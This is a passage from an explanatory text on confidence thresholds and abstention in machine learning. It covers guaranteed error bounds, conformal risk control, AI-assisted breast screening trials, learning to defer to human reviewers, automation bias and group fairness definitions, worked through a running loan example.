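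The choice of measure affects which confidence scores rank best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six image datasets, and the three best changed on five of the datasets when they used the AUGRC instead of the AURC. For a system already in use, they still recommend selective risk at the chosen threshold, because it is the chance that an answer someone has received is wrong. A developer who plans to automate only the cases the model is most confident about has good reason to focus on confident errors, because only those errors will reach anyone.

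### A threshold with a guarantee

Each point on a measured curve is an estimate, so if a developer tries many thresholds on a few hundred cases and keeps the best, that threshold will probably look better than it is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a procedure that accounts for this.

1. The developer sets aside a calibration set of m labelled cases and sorts them by the model's confidence.
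2. The developer chooses a limit on selective risk and a probability δ, the tolerable chance that the guarantee turns out false.
3. The software tries the confidence of the middle case as the threshold. It counts the cases n at or above it and the errors e among them.
4. From n and e it calculates an upper bound on the true selective risk.
5. If the bound is below the limit, the software tries a lower threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each attempt halves the remaining range, so about log₂ m attempts are enough.
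6. The software returns the last threshold together with its bound.

The bound b is the solution of

sum over j from 0 to e of C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing e errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. At any error rate above b, such a good result would have a probability below δ.

With no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For an error rate b of 1% and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 298.1, so the developer needs 299 accepted cases without an error. One error raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two raise it to 628.

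These figures apply to one threshold fixed in advance. Each additional threshold tried is another chance for a poor one to look good by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of attempts. With 5,000 calibration cases, their method makes 13 attempts, which raises the required number of error-free cases from 299 to 554. Only accepted cases count towards these totals, so a system that accepts 40% of cases would need about 750 labelled cases to get 299 accepted ones.

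The lender could not certify a 1% limit on defaults among its automatic approvals, because their true default rate is 1%. It could certify a 2% limit with a large enough sample. Three defaults in 300 past approvals would give an upper bound of about 2.6%, which is too high, but ten defaults in 1,000 would lower it to about 1.7%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on photographs with δ = 0.001, using about 5,000 calibration images for the two CIFAR sets and 25,000 for ImageNet. The table shows the coverage on fresh images. A dash means they report no result for that limit.

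| Limit on selective risk | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | – | – |
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| 10% | – | 59.5% | 65.0% |

The error rate on fresh images stayed below the bound in every test. The networks are old and newer ones would reach much higher coverage, but the tests still illustrate how a strict limit reduces coverage slightly on an easy task and eliminates most of it on a hard one. The procedure also can't make up for a poor confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that if the ranking is bad enough, the bound may be far from the limit the developer asked for.

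### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a newer method with a different promise. It limits the expected loss on the next case, averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, restates the original rule. For losses between 0 and 1 and a limit α, the developer takes the lowest threshold at which

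(sum of losses on the n calibration cases + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 stands for the next case, which is assumed to have the worst possible loss. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the next case were equally likely to arrive in any order.

Suppose the lender counts a loss of 1 whenever the system decides an application automatically and gets it wrong. With 999 calibration cases and a limit of 2%, the lender can choose the lowest threshold that gives at most 19 such errors. In the loan example, this would let the model decide just under 70% of applications.

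The original rule also requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any case. Generalized risk meets this condition because a higher threshold can only remove errors. Selective risk does not meet it, because a higher threshold can also drop correct answers. If a system accepts ten cases, including one error, and a higher threshold drops one correct answer, selective risk rises from one in ten to one in nine. The original guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly for losses that can increase with the threshold.

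The 2026 extension rewrites selective risk as an average over individual cases. A correct automatic answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one a loss of 1, and an abstention a loss of α. The average loss is at most α exactly when selective risk is at most α. The developer again takes the lowest threshold that satisfies the limit, but now has to check how stable it is. If adding or removing one calibration case hardly changes the losses, the threshold will work about as well on the next case as on the calibration set. Angelopoulos proves that when the instability is at most β, choosing the threshold with a limit of α − β guarantees a selective risk of at most α.

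For selective classification,

β ≤ 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] ÷ (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when one case drops out, and E[K] is its expected value. If the model ranks cases well, the error rate crosses the limit once and K is small. If the error rate hovers around the limit over a long stretch of the ranking, one case can move the threshold a long way.

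In practice the developer estimates β by resampling the calibration set many times. Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, and estimated β at 0.006. Over 100 repetitions, the uncorrected threshold gave slightly less than 90% accuracy and the corrected threshold gave slightly more. An older method called Learn then Test, which guarantees that at least 90% of calibration sets will lead to a safe threshold, abstained more often, and its results varied more.

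A guarantee for the average over calibration sets gives up less coverage, but it allows some of those sets to produce a threshold that breaks the limit, and a lender has only one set. For loans or scans, the high-probability version seems closer to what a regulator or patient would understand by a guarantee. Angelopoulos also acknowledges that the estimate of β has no proof yet, so the corrected method, though well tested, is not fully guaranteed.

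### What the guarantees leave out

Both kinds of guarantee apply to an average over all accepted cases, so the error rate can be much higher in one group of applicants if a lower rate elsewhere offsets it.

The average error rate also gives little information when the outcome that matters is rare. According to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026), more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. A program that labelled every scan normal would therefore miss every cancer, yet a certificate that its true error rate was below 1% would be correct. At a rate of about six cancers per 1,000 women, a sample of 299 scans has roughly a one in six chance of containing no cancers. A hospital would need a separate limit on missed cancers, with the 299 cases drawn from women who have cancer.

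The other gap is the assumption that future cases resemble the calibration set. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows how a threshold can become outdated. The researchers set thresholds for Google's mammography software on British scans from around 2016. In late 2023 they ran it at 12 screening sites in London, without letting it affect any woman's care. At the two services that run these sites, the software would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

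The software ranked the new scans as well as the old ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both, and only the threshold was wrong. New equipment was one likely reason. In the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues reset the thresholds, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had to go by the recall rate because nobody yet knew which of the women had cancer, and a new guarantee would have required knowing that.

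### Breast screening in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, the largest test of confidence thresholds in routine breast screening. PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall the woman.

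The software, made by the company Vara, had an upper and a lower threshold much like the lender's. Scans with a very low score got a "normal" tag. Scans with a very high score activated a "safety net". If the radiologist judged such a scan unsuspicious, the software showed a warning, marked the suspicious region and prompted a second look. The software gave no assessment of the scans in between. The developers set the thresholds on earlier German data so that about 60% of scans would get the tag and about 1.5% would activate the safety net. They therefore based the thresholds on coverage rather than on Chow's costs or a guaranteed error rate.

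Radiologists still read every scan, and this system, unlike the lender's, made no decisions by itself. The AI group consists of the women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the software's viewer.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Tagged normal | 154,891 (59.4%) | 107,164 (53.3%) |
| Tagged normal, cancer found by radiologists | 20 | 25 |
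| Safety net activated | 3,959 | 3,140 |
| Warning shown | 2,233 | – |
| Warning accepted | 1,077 | – |
| Cancer found after an accepted warning | 204 | – |

After statistical adjustment, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3, but that difference could be due to chance. The safety net probably explains much of the increase in detection. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 cancers found after a warning as ones that radiologists would otherwise have missed, though the other reader might have caught some of them.

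More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous. The rate of ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison is also less reliable than a randomised one. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing, for each scan, whether to use the software's viewer. Some read the tagged scans there and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the control group ended up with more of the suspicious scans. The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis plan to give more weight to scans that had a similar chance of landing in either group. The result held up in several checks, including a placebo analysis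 that correctly found almost no effect. The adjustment is careful, but it can only correct for influences that the researchers recorded. Some of the researchers also work for Vara.

Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans tagged "normal", or about one in 5,800. This is a minimum, because the study's follow-up was too short to count interval cancers, which would include any that both the software and the radiologists missed and that appeared before the next screening round. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the tagged scans in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). The tag may have made some radiologists less attentive, but with so few cancers the difference could also come from chance, or from the way radiologists sorted their scans.

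Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. The recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. These estimates come from scans that people did read, and they too lack data on interval cancers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* shows that such results depend on the settings. In one simulated workflow, where a single radiologist read some of the scans, the workload fell by 44%, but one cancer that routine double reading had found went undetected. In another, the workload fell by 37% and no such cancers were missed.

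Later trials have filled some of the gaps. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). But according to Eisemann and colleagues, the AI in that trial only determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan, so the trial does not test what happens when no radiologist reads a scan.

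In a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, scans that the software rated low-risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the workload fell by 63.6%. The trial was paired, so the same scans also went through standard double reading, where a radiologist could still catch a cancer that the software had ruled out.

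## What happens to the cases passed to a person

When a system abstains, a person has to decide instead. Whether that helps depends on how well the person does on the withheld cases, which are usually the hardest.

### The error rate of the whole system

Write c for coverage, r for selective risk and h for the reviewer's error rate on the withheld cases. Then

total error = c × r + (1 − c) × h.

Withholding more cases usually lowers r but gives h more weight. The table applies the formula to the loan model with two invented reviewers, a good one who gets 10% of the withheld applications wrong and a weak one who gets 40% wrong.

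| Coverage | Selective risk | Applications withheld | Total error, good reviewer | Total error, weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0% | 0 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 92% | 7.4% | 800 | 7.6% | 10.0% |
| 88% | 5.9% | 1,200 | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| 72.4% | 3.5% | 2,760 | 5.3% | 13.5% |
| 70% | 3.0% | 3,000 | 5.1% | 14.1% |

Total error falls at every step with the good reviewer, but with the weak one it stops falling at 92% coverage, and at 72.4% coverage it is higher than if the model had decided everything. Selective risk has dropped to 3.5% by then, so a lender that checked only the automatic decisions would think the system had improved. The increase in total error comes from the 1,560 applications with raw scores between 0.01 and 0.10, where the weak reviewer is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 17% for the model.

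When some errors cost more than others, the total cost can rise even as the error rate falls. At 88% coverage, the weak reviewer reduces errors from 1,200 to 1,000. But if a missed default costs three units and a lost customer costs one, their total cost rises from 2,160 to 2,376 units, because the reviewer approves 208 defaulters whom the model would have refused.

A 40% error rate is realistic for reviewers handling hard cases. In two experiments described below, online participants and hospital clinicians working without help both erred at about that rate.

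### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold reflects the model's weaknesses but not the reviewer's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment and therefore passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Their alternative, learning to defer, compares the model's expected error on each case with the person's and assigns the case to whichever has the lower expected error. Chow's rule is the special case in which a review has the same expected loss on every case.

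For the loan applicant who scored 0.27, automatic refusal costs 0.73 units on average, since 73% of such applicants would repay. Review by a person who errs 20% of the time costs 0.2 × (0.27 × 3 + 0.73 × 1), or about 0.31 units, excluding the reviewer's pay, so the system should pass the case on. But if the applicant is self-employed and the reviewer misjudges half of all self-employed applicants, review costs 0.77 units, and the model should refuse the loan itself.

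Madras and colleagues tested the idea with simulated reviewers. In one test, the task was to predict from records which US defendants would reoffend. The reviewer was a second classifier with one extra piece of information. The researchers reversed 30% of its answers about younger defendants, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The system learned to pass on more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger ones', and the best versions were more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone. However, the extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which is part of the answer and which no real reviewer could know.

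Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the idea into a simple training method. They add "pass to the person" to the network's list of categories. For a training case whose true category is y, the loss is

−ln(probability of y) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × ln(probability of passing).

The ideal network under this loss provably passes a case on exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Because one network learns both to answer cases and to pass them on, it can also give up accuracy on the cases that people handle well to improve on the others.

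A test of this with real human answers used a dataset in which about fifty crowd workers had labelled each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. A simulated person who gave one of these answers at random was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time and decided 52% of the images itself. A simpler method, which trains the classifier separately and then compares its confidence with an estimate of the person's, was right 95.1% of the time. That is no better than asking the person about every image, but it left the person with only about a fifth of the images instead of almost half. The better method therefore depends on how much the person's time costs.

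A combined system can be less fair than either the classifier or the reviewer alone. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a classifier for offensive tweets had a false positive rate 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. A simulated reviewer had a gap of only 3 points. When the simpler method divided the tweets between them, the combined gap was 45 points. With a reviewer who was somewhat less accurate on the other tweets, it was 15. The combined gap depends on which tweets go to the reviewer, so testing the classifier and reviewer separately is not enough to predict it.

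Both methods need data on human decisions. Ideally, a developer would have the person's answer and the true answer for the same cases, including easy ones that nobody would send for review. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 of their training images, so they trained another model to predict people's mistakes on the remaining 50,000. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later attempts to reduce this burden, using methods that ask only some experts about each case, handle missing answers, or pass cases to people who were not in the training data. For refused loan applicants, the true answer is also missing.

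### Reviewers' time

The basic rule sends a case to a person whenever the person is likelier to be right, no matter how many cases are already waiting. Later versions limit the workload. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe one with a minimum coverage, which caps the share of cases that people receive. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, give every model and person a fixed share of the work. They prove that the best policy sends each case to the one with the highest value of

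expected accuracy − price of capacity,

where the price is higher for those whose time is scarcer. If a hospital's radiologists can read 10% of the scans and a model handles the rest, the radiologists should get the 10% on which their advantage over the model is largest. These need not be the scans on which the model is least confident, since some of those may be hopeless for everyone. In practice nobody knows the accuracies or prices in advance. The software estimates accuracy from results and raises a reviewer's price when that reviewer has received more than the agreed share.

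For a lender with a plain confidence threshold, the number of reviewers can determine the threshold. Suppose the 10,000 applications arrive over 20 working days, or 500 a day. At 88% coverage, the system passes 60 a day to reviewers. If each review takes half an hour, a reviewer finishes about 15 a day, so the lender needs at least four reviewers. With three, the backlog grows by 15 applications a day and reaches 300 by the end of the month, almost seven days' work. The lender can hire someone, let applicants wait, or pass only 45 applications a day to reviewers. The last option raises coverage to 91%, whatever threshold the lender had calculated from the costs of errors.

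Four reviewers would not be enough either, because applications arrive irregularly. In the simplest queueing model, which treats the team as one fast reviewer, the average time from referral to decision, in working days, is 1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals). With a capacity of 60 cases a day, applicants wait on average a sixth of a working day if 54 cases arrive daily and a full day if 59 do, and the queue grows without limit if 60 do.

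*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) adds review queues to learning to defer. Earlier work assumed that a person answers immediately and that each deferral carries a fixed penalty. On a social media platform, however, posts wait for moderators, and both the number of posts and the capacity to review them change over time. The queue also slows learning, because the model gets labels only for posts it passed to a moderator, and only after the review is finished. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the same kind of delayed feedback with language models and busy experts.

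Long queues may also make reviewers less accurate. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists at mammography workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Two recent methods try to account for changes in a reviewer's accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats accuracy as a function of the work already done and sets both a lower and an upper limit on the workload. Mou and colleagues instead feed the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers into the network that chooses who decides. Their method was more accurate than standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The reviewers were simulated, though for the photographs their changes in accuracy followed those of real annotators.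 The method also needs someone to check reviewers' answers soon after they give them, which is feasible for photographs but not for loans, where a default may come years later.

### What reviewers should be told

Most of these evaluations use answers that people gave on their own, on the assumption that they would answer the same way after a system abstained. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption by asking people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The system abstained whenever its score fell between two cut-offs, which the researchers set so that it abstained on about 1% of images. Abstaining on more would have raised the expected accuracy, but they considered 1% an acceptable amount of human work.

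In one study, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 images on which an AI model had abstained. For 20 images they got no information about the model, for 20 they learned that it had abstained, for 20 they saw its prediction, and for 20 they saw both. The model's predictions were right for exactly half of the images. People were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% when they learned only that the model had abstained. The researchers suggest that the message made people concentrate harder, but they didn't measure this.

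Showing people the model's prediction reduced their accuracy overall. Seeing only the prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points where the model was wrong, and raised it by only 5.1 where the model was right. People already tended to agree with the correct predictions, so they had less to gain from seeing them. They also followed the model more when they were unsure of their own judgement. This tendency to rely too much on automated advice, called automation bias, was strongest on the kind of case that a system should withhold.

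The images that the model got wrong were also harder for people. Without seeing the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images that the model got right but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images that the system withheld. A rough adjustment to that mix puts the participants' accuracy at about 60%, only two points higher than the model's. Yet earlier volunteers had been right on about 96% of a much broader set of images. Some of the difference may come from experience, but a reviewer's general accuracy is clearly a poor guide to their accuracy on withheld images.

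Bondi and colleagues did not expect the same message to work everywhere, and a newer experiment supports their caution. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to treat hospital patients described in an online survey. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions and a few of the right ones.

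The table gives the results for the conditions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positive rate (unnecessary treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negative rate (missed treatment) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad advice was better than showing it, and it brought unnecessary treatments back to their earlier level. But clinicians missed more treatments than they had without AI. Some may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that it was not. The AI still showed predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn attention to those. Bondi's experiment had only one question per image, so this could not happen there.

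Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference. However, the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, whereas a real confidence threshold would let some wrong predictions reach clinicians.

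For a lender, both experiments support hiding the model's proposed decision from the reviewer of a withheld case. They also mean that the lender has to measure h in the real workflow, with the message reviewers will see.

### Whether people correct a biased recommendation

Many systems give a recommendation in every case instead of abstaining, and rely on a person to catch the bad ones. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination. To test whether such oversight works, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

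Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people. For the hiring task, they had earlier done a set of sums, and for the lending task, they had decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well or repaid a lot. About a third of them worked alone. Another third got grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

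The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical, and they followed both AIs to the same extent. Those who worked alone favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI and became a preference for men among those who used the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices equally in all three groups.

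Gaudeul and colleagues do not attribute this to automation bias, because participants followed the AI too little. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their limited reliance on the AI passed on its bias without improving their earnings. Real loan officers might behave differently, since the stakes were small and participants saw little more than a list of six characteristics for each applicant. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a person's approval removes discrimination from a recommendation.

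In interviews afterwards, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when they should override an AI and whether their past decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends setting guidelines for overriding the AI, regularly monitoring the decisions humans and AI make together, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

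### What a person can add

In most of these experiments, the person had the same information as the model, or very little more. Those experiments therefore did not test the best argument for human review, which is that a person can find out things that are not in the data. A doctor can order another test, and a loan officer can ask to see an employment contract.

Such information can reduce costs substantially. Suppose a contract separates the applicants who score 0.27 into two halves, with default rates of 10% and 44%. Refusing everyone costs 0.73 units per applicant, as before. Approving the first half costs 0.30 units per applicant and refusing the second costs 0.56, for an average of 0.43. No model trained on the application form alone could achieve this. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews similarly thought their value lay in judging an applicant's particular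 situation and qualities that are hard to record, but they could not do this in the experiment.

Human review also gives applicants someone to appeal to. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A reviewer can listen to an explanation, correct a record that lists the debt of someone else with the same name, and give reasons for a refusal. An applicant may reasonably value this even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the model, but the formula for total error does not include this benefit. Reviewers need time to make enquiries and the authority to change the outcome. Ruggieri and Pugnana warn that if there are too few such reviewers, people whose cases are passed to them may get a late decision or none at all.

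## How fairness constraints are built into a classifier

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who worked with a biased AI let its bias affect their decisions. A developer who wants outcomes or errors to be spread evenly across groups therefore has good reason to build that requirement into the classifier or its decision rule. To do so, the developer has to write the requirement as an equation, and researchers have proposed several that conflict with one another.

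### Four definitions

Each definition requires some rate to be the same in both groups. P(flag | default, A) is the share of group A's defaulters whom the model flags, and the other expressions work the same way.

- Demographic parity: P(flag | A) = P(flag | B).
- Equalized odds: P(flag | default, A) = P(flag | default, B) and P(flag | repay, A) = P(flag | repay, B).
- Equal opportunity: P(approve | repay, A) = P(approve | repay, B).
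- Predictive parity: P(default | flag, A) = P(default | flag, B).

The loan model flags 12% of group A and 24% of group B, so it violates demographic parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this definition of fairness well suited to hiring and admissions, where an institution may want or be legally required to accept the same proportion of each group. A developer can also check it without knowing who would have repaid. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This could happen unintentionally if the lender had little data on the smaller group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model, which would flag 10% of group A and 20% of group B.

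Hardt and colleagues instead propose equalized odds, which requires that people with the same actual outcome face the same risk of a mistake, whichever group they belong to. A perfect model always satisfies this definition, and a model that works well only for the majority fails it. The loan model meets half of the definition, since its true positive rates are equal across groups but its false positive rates are not.

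Equal opportunity requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Hardt and colleagues define it as equal true positive rates, because they count the good outcome as positive. In the loan example, default is the positive outcome, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. The model approves 93.3% of repayers in group A and 85% in group B.

The loan model does satisfy predictive parity, since half of the flagged applicants in each group would default. Defenders of predictive parity want a flag to mean the same thing in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain the reason for a closely related condition, that scores be calibrated within each group. If a score of 0.27 meant a 20% risk in one group and a 35% risk in the other, a loan officer would have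 an incentive to treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group. Calibration within groups does not guarantee predictive parity. If most flagged applicants in group A scored just above 0.25 and most of those in group B scored near 0.9, flags would be right far more often in group B, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

All four definitions use only decisions, outcomes and group membership, which limits what they can reveal. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two imaginary populations. In one, the best score relies partly on something like the language a person speaks at home, which predicts repayment only by revealing the person's group. In the other, the best score is the person's wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and differs between groups. Many people would call only the first score discriminatory. Yet scores, outcomes and groups are jointly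 distributed identically in both populations, so no test that uses only this information can tell the two scores apart. Hardt and colleagues recommend using their criterion to find possible problems to investigate, since it can't prove that a system is fair.

### The conflict

These definitions were at odds in a public dispute over COMPAS, software from the company Northpointe that estimates how likely a US defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that its high-risk ratings satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and showed that both claims were correct and that one led to the other.

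Call the share of flags that are right the precision, and write p for a group's base rate. Then

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate.

The identity follows from counting flags as shares of all applicants in the group. The share of correct flags is p × true positive rate, and for every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision mistaken ones. Dividing the share of mistaken flags by the share of repayers, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

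In the loan example, precision is 50% and the true positive rate is 60% in both groups, so the false positive rate is

- (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 1 × 0.6 = 6.7% in group A,
- (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × 1 × 0.6 = 15% in group B.

If two groups have equal precision and detection rates, only base rates can make their false positive rates differ, and the lender cannot control base rates. In Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and detection, these base rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also detected a larger share of black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

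Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for repayers in both groups. Call these averages y for defaulters and x for repayers. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p ÷ (1 − p).

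For group A this means x = (1 − y) ÷ 9, and for group B x = (1 − y) ÷ 4. Both can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only when the model makes no mistakes or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies when people assign the scores.

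### Changing the base rates

Both proofs take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, ask what happens when people respond to the rule and an institution can adjust the stakes, meaning how much a person gains from a favourable decision. In their model, each person decides whether to comply with some requirement, such as a tax rule, and complies if

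cost of complying ≤ stakes × (chance of a favourable decision for those who comply − chance for those who don't).

The institution first uses randomised decisions to give both groups the same error rates. It then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each complies. This makes the base rates equal, so predictive parity also holds.

In one of Penn and Patty's examples, half of one group but only 16% of the other would comply without any incentive, because compliance costs are higher throughout the second group. Raising the stakes for the second group alone brings its compliance up to 50%, but identical decisions then have different consequences in the two groups. Penn and Patty prove that equalising compliance requires this difference whenever one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution. If the cost distributions cross, equal stakes can equalise compliance.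 In a second example, equal stakes bring both groups up to 84%, but in a third they equalise the groups only by penalising compliance, which leaves both at 16%.

The argument relies on one of the exceptions in the impossibility results instead of refuting them, and it applies only to some decisions. Penn and Patty exclude diagnoses and past crimes, which no incentive can change. The argument applies only partly to loans. Better terms for approved borrowers in group B might lead some who would otherwise default to repay, but they would do little for a borrower who defaults after losing a job.

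### Before training: reweighting

A developer who has chosen a definition of fairness can enforce it in the training data, during training, or in the decisions of a finished model.

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. Kamiran and Calders proposed it in 2012, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). The aim is to remove the statistical link between group and outcome, so each case gets the weight

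number of such cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated ÷ actual number.

Overall, 12% of the lender's applicants would default. If the lender's training data had the same composition as the loan example, the weights would be as follows.

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would default | 800 | 960 | 1.20 |
| Group A, would repay | 7,200 | 7,040 | 0.98 |
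| Group B, would default | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |
| Group B, would repay | 1,600 | 1,760 | 1.10 |

The weighted data have a default rate of 12% in both groups. If the model can tell the groups apart, directly or through correlated features, it learns to give group B lower scores. Its predicted odds of default for that group are multiplied by 0.60 ÷ 1.10. The applicant from group B who scored 0.27 would now score about 0.17, and the lender would approve the loan. But 27% of such applicants would still default, so the scores are no longer calibrated within the group.

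Reweighting works with any training algorithm that accepts weights. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) points out that altering the data also lets an organisation reduce bias before releasing the data to others. The drawback is that altering the data doesn't let the developer control the gap that remains in the finished model.

### During training: a game between learner and auditor

The simplest way to constrain training is to add a penalty to the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

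error + λ × gap between groups.

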